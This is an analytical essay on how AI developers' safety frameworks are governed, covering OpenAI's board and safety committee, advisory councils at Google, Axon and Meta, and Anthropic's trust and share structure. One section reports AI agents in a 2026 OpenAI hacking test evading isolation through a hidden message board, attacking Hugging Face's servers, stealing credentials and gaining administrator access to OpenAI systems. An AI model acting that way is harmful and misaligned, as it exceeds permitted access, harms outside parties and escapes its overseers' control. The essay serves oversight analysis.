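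OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman. But a board cannot run an AI developer without engineers and money, and the people who supplied both wanted him back. A board's legal authority is much weaker when the people it depends on can credibly threaten to leave.

It is less clear how far this applies to safety frameworks. The directors were removing a chief executive, not revising a rule, and OpenAI did not publish its first Preparedness Framework until the following month. Most amendments would not provoke a revolt. The dismissal is better evidence about the rare case in which a board delays a very profitable model by refusing to loosen a threshold. Investors and staff might then react much as they did in 2023, although a published rule would make the board's decision easier to explain. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in *The Economist* that this kind of self-regulation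 would "end up unenforceable" without external oversight.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI acquired some external oversight almost by accident. In December 2024 it published a proposal to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. A nonprofit cannot give up its assets as freely as an ordinary owner can, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California were already examining the company's plans. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI changed course in May 2025, and that October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for a list of concessions.

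Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore help remove a director who annoyed them by defending a safety rule, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

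The most unusual term in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General is that the board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides a safety or security issue. A director of a normal public benefit corporation could vote to loosen a threshold because delaying a launch would cost too much, but an OpenAI director who voted for that reason would breach the company's charter.

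A director could still reach the same result by other reasoning. A company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others build AI, and it needs revenue to pursue any mission. Anthropic used a version of the first argument when it gave up its undertaking to pause, and a person can sincerely find it convincing. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Since the Foundation spends its money on charity, a director might honestly believe that a higher share price serves the mission. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will incline the nonprofit towards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The rule probably constrains what directors put in the minutes more than what they decide, though even that has some value if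 a court or an attorney general later reads the minutes.

The Mint article reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. The filing did not amend the mission, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and keeps it as it stood. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from late October 2026, mistakenly treats the change as the removal of safety from the nonprofit's mission, though the new wording may still reflect how the company thinks.

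### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the framework's thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings. The chair also receives the information the directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. The nonprofit must notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority.

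These terms also give the public a representative who can go to court, which Anthropic's structure did not offer when Israel described it. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as letting the attorneys general step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But they would have to prove those reasons, and the group wants the committee to record its reasoning when it makes each important decision. California can also bring disputes under the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

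Some critics thought from the start that the nonprofit would never use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was a little unfair, because the directors had tried to do so in 2023.

Better evidence came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

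Kolter's testimony is the strongest public evidence that the committee does something, but it is limited because the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee never asked it to give up much. The 2023 board also met no serious resistance until it tried to do something that investors and staff could not accept.

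### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened over a weekend in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. A decision about a release could not have prevented this failure of OpenAI's safety oversight.

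According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

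OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, and one team noticed it that month without understanding its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the problem and resumed testing three days later, and the agents soon found another way to communicate. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

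It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this beforehand. It would be harsh to blame part-time directors for missing something in May that engineers had seen and misread. The advice of 27 June is more troubling, because by then staff had judged whether a risky test should continue, and a committee that oversees safety in "model development" might expect to hear of that.

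The chair's right to information may not have helped. He receives what the company's directors receive, so if managers do not tell the board about a problem, he knows no more about it than the other directors. A board can demand almost any document in the company, but it has to know that there is something to ask for. This weakens the argument that directors have the best access to information, because their access is excellent only once someone has noticed a problem and reported it to them.

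Not For Private Gain goes further and lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission. The incident does not establish that. The rule binds directors, but staff made the known decisions, and nobody has shown that money influenced them. Staff may have misjudged the danger. The incident does suggest weak oversight, which a rule about directors' motives was unlikely to fix.

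### Part-time directors and unclear powers

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may mean less than the critics think, but it was an odd description of a nonprofit that is supposed to check the company.

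The company's employees may be helping the committee, even though there is no public evidence of it. If the committee does lack staff, the nonprofit's board can require the company to provide them. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The critics suspect that the company is withholding resources from the committee, but it is just as possible that the nonprofit has not asked for more.

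How the company organises its safety work also affects how much a small committee can learn. Constantin reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams, so no single team saw every kind of catastrophic risk together. OpenAI replied that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The committee therefore has one person to question, but is also quite dependent on that person's account.

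The limits of the committee's authority are less clear. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" action, and it has not published the contract containing the approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's powers. Readers of the memorandum cannot tell whether the committee must approve a risky training run, a contract with the military or a change to the Preparedness Framework.

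OpenAI has responded to some of this, mostly by adding people. After the attack, it said the committee would oversee its investigation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which satisfied the requirement for a second director who serves the nonprofit alone. His appointment came after the critics had published their complaints about the committee's capacity, and it gives the committee more expertise.

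OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin independently assessing its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. If their findings reach the committee directly, its members will no longer depend entirely on managers for evidence. Neither the assessments nor direct reporting would settle the question about the committee's scope.

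The company's first annual report on its mission would be the natural place for an answer. The memorandum requires fully public reports "at least annually", so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it does not seem to have appeared by late November. Public authorities may get answers sooner. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

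### Does power over a release amount to power over the framework?

There is a decent argument that the committee protects the framework's purpose, because it can halt a model that the framework would let through. If management raised the score at which a biology test signals danger, the committee could ignore the new score and block the release anyway. On this view, it hardly matters who writes the thresholds, since the committee can always reject a launch it thinks unsafe.

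But a framework also determines which questions reach the committee. When a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI's staff must write a report defending their safeguards. If a looser definition keeps the model below the threshold, they no longer have to write that report, and directors with other jobs may have no reason to look. The committee could still stop the release, but it would not get the warning that usually prompts someone to use that power.

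A veto over releases also comes late, because rules about testing, training and internal use matter well before anyone proposes a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in a test. The committee can probably act at these earlier stages, since its authority covers development as well as deployment and halting a release is only the most drastic measure named. But someone still has to write the rules for these stages, and stopping a model doesn't supply a missing rule. Despite the committee's powers, the Preparedness Framework was not updated before a model reached the Critical threshold. It is also unclear whether the committee could waive a rule that had become pointlessly strict.

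OpenAI's second framework shows how much can change without any release. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It lacks the duty to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it applies largely to models used outside the company. But it is the framework that California's AI safety law enforces, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The older framework still matters because OpenAI has not withdrawn its stricter promises, but OpenAI has given the weaker ones more legal force. It is not public whether the committee approved that choice or only saw the document.

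Halting a release also does not set a rule for later releases. Outsiders can compare a published threshold with what the company later does, but they learn nothing about the next model from a private request for a delay. The committee could be strict for years and then become lenient after a change of members, without changing any published text.

All this would matter less if the committee's approval right covered amendments. A change to the framework does look like an action relating to safety and security. If it counts as one, OpenAI already has a revision body with real power. But other evidence suggests that the right doesn't cover amendments. The memorandum lists six things the company cannot do without the nonprofit's written approval, including changing its stated mission and its corporate governance guidelines. Amending the safety framework is not on the list. Under the Preparedness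 Framework, the chief executive or a designee decides on changes, subject to the committee's review.

The mission is better protected than the framework. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. It doesn't have to give notice of a new definition of High, even though a company that wanted to escape its obligations would find it far easier to redefine a threshold than to announce a new mission. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the contract, and could go further by adding the framework to the list of six. With that addition, the committee's part-time members would have to read every revision closely enough to understand what they were approving.

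## What can a council achieve if it can only advise?

An advisory council is much easier to set up than a committee that can block decisions. Directors keep their authority, investors have little to fear, and the company can recruit people who would never join its board. But the company can ignore the council's advice. Google, DeepMind, Axon and Meta each announced or promised an outside council between 2014 and 2019, and the results ranged from cancellation after nine days to more than 300 policy recommendations.

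### The case for advice without a vote

A safety framework covers biology, computer security, AI research and law, and few boards can seat experts in all of them. A council can be larger and can bring in a specialist for a single question. It can also attract academics who could not take on a director's workload or legal duties.

An adviser can say plainly that a safeguard is worth having even though it will lose money, because advisers don't have a director's duties to shareholders. The company takes on little legal risk by listening, since its directors still make the decision.

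Discussion may also be more candid when a council can only advise. Managers might show a half-formed plan to people who cannot veto it, and advisers can mention every doubt without having to decide whether it is serious enough to stop a launch.

Finally, published advice can make it easier to hold a company accountable for a bad decision. If the company rejects a warning and the safeguard then fails, regulators, journalists and litigants can use the dated document against it. A private request, like those OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee made for delays, leaves no such record.

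Managers will share less with a council, though, if they expect to read about their plans in a public report. The council can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by deliberating in private and publishing only its advice. Publicity also works only if the company cares what outsiders think, and that can change.

### Google and DeepMind

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. They were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions but did not promise to respond to the council's advice. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved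 the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Google could end its council as easily as it had announced it, because the council had no charter, no money of its own and no fixed term. People usually focus instead on the poor choice of members. Google was responding to a staff revolt rather than to unwelcome advice, so the case is poor evidence that companies close councils that criticise them. But little would have stopped Google from closing the council for that reason.

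The ethics board for DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, is harder to assess because Google did not publish its members, remit or advice. Google promised DeepMind's founders the board when it bought the company in January 2014. In 2019 *1843*, a sister magazine of *The Economist*, reported that the founders had secured an agreement giving the board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If so, the board formally had more than advisory power. Later press accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, hosted by Elon Musk at his company SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, that December.

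The board may have influenced something in private, but there is no public sign of it. Outsiders could not complain that Google had broken the agreement because they could not read it.

### Axon's drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts in technology, law, policing and civil liberties. In its first report in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and other groups. Axon publicly agreed not to sell it. This is about as clear a success as an advisory body can have, because the company gave up a product that police forces might well have bought.

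The board later spent more than a year considering a limited trial in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed this much broader plan. Its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and they objected publicly when it did not. Within days, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had paused the project and nine board members had resigned.

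A long private deliberation and a clear vote did not prevent the announcement, but public criticism and the threat of mass resignation stopped the work almost at once. Members can resign only once, though, and after they leave they no longer advise the company. In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. The technology had improved since 2019, and the board's conditions allowed for that, but most of the people who had set those conditions were no longer on the board to judge whether Axon had met them.

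### What binds Meta and what does not

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the most elaborate of these bodies. Its Oversight Board has reviewed the company's decisions about users' posts since 2020 and had 21 members by late 2025. The board has authority over individual posts but can only advise on general policy, so the common comparison to a supreme court is misleading.

The Oversight Board's charter requires Meta to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law (Oversight Board, 2023). The bylaws the board adopted in June 2025 give Meta seven days to restore or remove the post (Oversight Board, 2025). The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and can give a "policy advisory opinion" when Meta asks for one. Meta does not have to follow either, but must reply publicly within 60 days.

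For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a body that could stop one model's release but could only suggest changes to the thresholds for all later models. The power over single cases is narrow. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 65 decisions that year and 558,235 appeals. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that individual rulings were very meaningful in themselves. He sees them mainly as leverage for wider changes.

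Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board, and a majority of the individual trustees who oversee the board's money and administration, so neither Meta nor the board can change the board's powers alone. Meta appoints the trustees, but the charter forbids them to remove a board member over a content decision.

This protection has two gaps. First, the trust agreement prevails over the charter if they conflict, so the charter is only as secure as the procedure for changing the agreement. The Oversight Board (2025) lists a further amendment to that agreement in December 2025. The more serious gap is that the charter does not protect the rules the board applies. The board judges posts against Meta's content policies and values, and Meta can rewrite the policies without the board's consent. If Meta dislikes how the board reads a rule, it can obey the ruling and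 then change the rule.

### How many recommendations Meta carried out

Meta most recently reported, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it had committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility is a fairly small commitment. The board's count, from August 2025, is older but more useful because it separates what Meta has shown from what it has only claimed.

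| Status on 18 August 2025, by the board's count | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

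The rows add up to 315, although the board gives a total of 317. On these figures, Meta had demonstrably carried out 19% of the recommendations in full and another 15% in part. The board's headline figure of 74% also includes work in progress and claims without published proof. The Oversight Board went further in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its review of its first five years, where it wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. Its own table does not support that claim. An advisory body has some incentive to count generously, since a low figure would cast doubt on its usefulness as well as on the company.

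Many of the unfinished items may still be completed. The number fully implemented had risen by 15 since the previous annual report, and the number partly implemented by 17.

Meta's label "complete" also does not always mean that Meta did what the board asked. In 2024 the board asked Meta to give researchers quick access to a new data library after it closed an older tool, CrowdTangle. The board would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of the tool's former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access within three weeks. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share such a list, citing privacy, and described improvements to the application process instead. It marked the item "complete" and implemented "in part", and said there would be no further updates. Because the board had published its test in advance, any reader can see that Meta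 did not meet it.

Some of the board's advice clearly changed Meta's rules. Meta had been removing posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The board found that this word led to more removals than any other, often of posts that did not praise violence. Meta largely accepted the board's advice to drop the blanket ban while keeping the rule's purpose. The board's data team then measured a 19.5% rise in daily posts containing the word, among posts with more than 50,000 views. The team compared two periods, so events in the news could account for part of the rise.

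The board also examined "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts, and made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted to the board that the programme had "a lack of governance", and later reported that it was clearing most of the review queue far faster. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek gave the board credit for such reforms and for its independence, though the article's title suggests that considerable doubt remained.

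### The change Meta did not ask about

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta cut back fact-checking and loosened its rules on discussing immigration and gender identity. According to Platformer, the announcement "blindsided" Meta's Oversight Board. The board first welcomed the news about fact-checking. By April it was sharply critical and urged Meta to assess the possible harm, as GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* reports, but the new rules were already in force.

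Meta did not break the charter, which allows the company to request an opinion but doesn't require it to. Later that year, Meta asked the board how to expand Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, outside the United States. The board accepted the request, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents it as a highlight of the period. Meta could therefore adopt a policy at home without asking the board, then seek its advice on extending that policy abroad.

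Platformer offers a political explanation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had once seen the board as protection against regulation, and he needed that protection less after Trump's return. If that is right, the pressure on a company to follow advice depends heavily on what it fears from governments and the public, and that pressure can ease just when the company wants to make its largest changes.

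Dependence on Meta's funding may also have made the board more cautious. Facebook first put $130 million in the trust for six years, according to Lawfare. Meta cannot take back money it has given, but it decides whether to give more. Its latest addition funds the board for about two and a half years from the announcement, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), and the board did not disclose the amount. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, told Platformer that this arrangement "limits their willingness to push back". She gave the board a C but still thought the experiment worth doing.

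The board could depend less on Meta by working for other companies. But in April 2026, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed an Engadget report that Meta had so far declined to move forward with the idea.

### Consulting, answering and obtaining consent

A company can owe an outside body three different duties: to ask for its advice before acting, to respond to that advice (ideally in public and with reasons), and to obtain its consent before acting. Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's policy advice and needs the Board's consent to amend the charter, but it does not have to consult the Board before changing a content rule.

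| Council | Asked before major decisions | Public answer required | Secure funding | Published its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | No duty announced | No duty announced | None announced | Never met |
| DeepMind, from 2014 | Not known | Not known | Not known | No |
| Axon, 2018–2022 | On the police trial, but not on drones in schools | Not known, though Axon answered in 2019 | Not known | Yes |
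| Meta's Oversight Board, on policy | When Meta chooses | Yes, within 60 days | Past grants secure, renewal up to Meta | Yes |

Only the two councils that published their advice had visible effects. Four cases can't prove that publication was the cause, and the table would miss any success achieved in private. Still, Axon retreated in 2022 so soon after public criticism that publicity probably mattered there. Secure funding seems to help a council survive more than it helps it persuade the company. The Oversight Board has outlasted the others, yet it had no influence on Meta's largest recent change to its rules.

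For a body that revises a safety framework, the right to be asked first is probably the most valuable of the four, because a framework can change completely in one rewrite. But this right is weak alone, because a company could send advisers a finished text the night before adopting it and record that it had consulted them. Anthropic's published duty to consult its Trust does not rule this out. Advisers would also need the full draft, the evidence behind it, a minimum time to respond, and the right to publish their advice before the new text took effect.

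Axon's board could have blocked the police trial if it had held a right of consent. But Axon might never have created a board with that power, or might have stopped bringing it difficult proposals. A company gives up less when it agrees only to consult a board and respond to its advice, so it is more likely to agree, and to be open with the board afterwards.

Meta's 60-day deadline for answering advice would also need changing for an AI developer. Anthropic's last four revisions came only weeks apart, so under that deadline it could have brought a new version into force before answering advice on the previous one.

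## Can an independent trust hold a company to its founders' purpose?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose company directors, which none of the outside councils at Google, Axon or Meta could do. Anthropic's directors approve every change to the company's safety framework. The trustees don't vote on those changes, but they have a say in who does. How much influence this gives them depends on how many directors they can really replace and on who can overrule them. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it changed how many directors the trustees can replace and probably also who can overrule them.

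### How the Trust works

In most companies, directors answer only to the shareholders, who elect them and can remove them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement serves the public badly if a company's products can seriously harm people who have no dealings with it and so, unlike customers, can't negotiate or go elsewhere. The law on public benefit corporations lets directors consider these people but doesn't make directors answer to them. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of stockholder, with power over the board and no financial reason to favour profit.

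An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of beneficiaries, and Anthropic chose this form for its trust. The trust shares the company's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its five trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance that aim with the interests of its stockholders and of the people the company affects.

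In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but it worded this aim differently in later versions (Willison, 2026). Both wordings are broad enough to fit almost any safety policy, so they do little to help a trustee judge whether a particular threshold is too loose.

The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the design, which the three drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised them a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure and thought young companies often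 work best with few people to satisfy.

The trustees also receive advance notice of some major board actions, but the notice gives them no power to stop those actions. Their right to information is more useful. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, and it can refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. On paper, the trustees could ask who wanted a threshold changed and what the company expected its next model to do.

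Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. They can enforce only the terms of the Trust, but those terms include the interests of stockholders, so investors might sue trustees who ignored profit. Morley and colleagues mention no one outside the company and its investors who could sue trustees for ignoring safety. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

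### What the Trust can do about the safety policy

When Anthropic's managers propose a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board must consult the Trust but can adopt the change even if the Trust objects. Afterwards, the trustees can remove Class T directors who voted for the change and elect others, who could vote to restore the old text, but they can't tell any director how to vote. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the Trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors".

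The trustees could remove directors in response to a sudden and obvious betrayal, such as a board abandoning the policy to rescue a product launch. This power is much less suited to gradual drift, because no sensible trustee would dismiss a director over one footnote about insider threats or one new definition of a "doubling" in AI progress. The trustees do not appear to have removed a director over any revision so far. They may have agreed with every revision, or they may have thought removal was too severe a response.

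The threat of removal may still influence decisions out of public view. A director chosen by the trustees has some reason to take their advice seriously before a vote, and Anthropic's designers were counting on this. Outsiders would not see this influence, because a proposal that managers dropped after a difficult conversation with the trustees would never appear in a changelog.

Version 3.2 gave the trustees a more proportionate tool, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The right covers Anthropic's reports on its models, not amendments to the policy, but the trustees could use a review to inform their response to an amendment. If Anthropic proposed to loosen its threshold for automated research, they could request a review of its latest report's claims about that threshold and bring the findings to the consultation. This would work only if the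 board consulted them early enough to allow for a review.

The Trust also has no direct power over management. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen three of the five directors. That is accurate but slightly misleading, because a board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Trustees who controlled a majority of the board could bring about a dismissal by choosing directors who wanted one.

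### Control after the share offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each, for roughly $93.5 billion before costs. Trading began on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.

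Anthropic published seven drafts of its registration statement, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. All seven are on the regulator's EDGAR database. A lawyer compared them in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) and found that the first draft left control with the Trust and gave the founders no special share. In a later draft, Anthropic added a single Class F share, which carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote on all matters put to stockholders generally. The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company made up of seven co-founders.

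| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

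A majority of the founders decides how Founder LLC votes, so any four of them can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they are deadlocked, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. New shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

In the filing, Anthropic says that Class T directors will form a majority of the board. They will hold four of the seven seats, but the Trust has less control over the fourth. According to the Associated Press, the trustees elect three directors directly, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the remaining director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

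Suppose the three directors elected by the founders' side want to loosen a capability threshold and the Trust's three directors oppose it. If the seventh director votes to loosen it, the amendment passes. The trustees can replace their own three directors, but that wouldn't change the result because those three already oppose the amendment. To replace the seventh, they need the committee's consent. If the seventh director instead votes against the amendment, the founders can't install a friendlier one unless the Trust nominates that person. Each side can therefore block the other's candidate, and neither can easily remove whoever gets the seat. Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would have chosen three of five directors, and the lawyers' account mentions no consent requirement.

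Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board, as Reuters explained in a report carried by KSL. Anthropic has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on its nominating committee. It's a little odd that the Trust's control of the board has allowed a founder to help limit that control.

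This matters for the safety policy because the founders also run the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy. He then votes on them as a director, on a board that his sister Daniela chairs. Both have a vote in Founder LLC, which largely decides who holds three of the board's other votes, including their own. The trustees can remove directors who are too compliant, but not the people most likely to propose a change.

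The founders, unlike the trustees, also have a large financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which come to about 1.7 billion shares, worth some $165 billion at the first day's closing price. (The count includes some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that he may only be able to vote.) They have pledged to give 80% of their stakes to charity, which considerably weakens their financial incentive, but the remaining fifth would still be worth about $33 billion.

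The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A drug company's chief executive has relevant experience of holding back products until the safety evidence is good enough. But neither man has a background in AI research, so the committee will probably depend on the company's staff or outside reviewers for technical questions. It isn't clear that the committee could block an amendment to the safety policy by itself.

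### When the founders or the Trust's share are gone

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share begins to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Because successors count, founder control could outlast the founders.

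Once the share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought up Anthropic's ordinary shares would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors elected by ordinary shareholders. This protects the board against a takeover whether or not the board is careful.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems right if the Trust's powers survive until then, because the largest rival block of votes will be gone. The trustees' influence over the safety policy could therefore grow over time, but the most dangerous models may well arrive while the founders are still in charge.

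Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no duty to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is rather weak, because the directors would have the same duties as directors at any public benefit corporation, and nobody independent would choose them.

### Who can overrule the trustees

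The Trust has never been completely secure against stockholders. The 2023 design allowed material changes to the Trust or its rights in three ways. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees could elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and raised the required majority as the Trust gained power.

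*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this arrangement. Anthropic had published neither the Trust's agreement nor the size of the supermajority, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Zach Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the voting thresholds. He found nothing obviously worse than he had feared, which reassured him slightly, but his concerns remained in some form.

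Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold for overruling the trustees at 75% of the voting power until November 2025. The entry was compiled automatically and is not strong evidence. The site's own check rated it only partly correct, because the charter offered an alternative. A majority of the founders' stock and a majority of the investors' preferred stock could apparently overrule the trustees together. If so, the trustees were less protected than the 75% figure suggests.

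Some form of override appears to have survived the offering. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on special matters through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Class E expires when the founders' share does, so such an override would presumably end then too.

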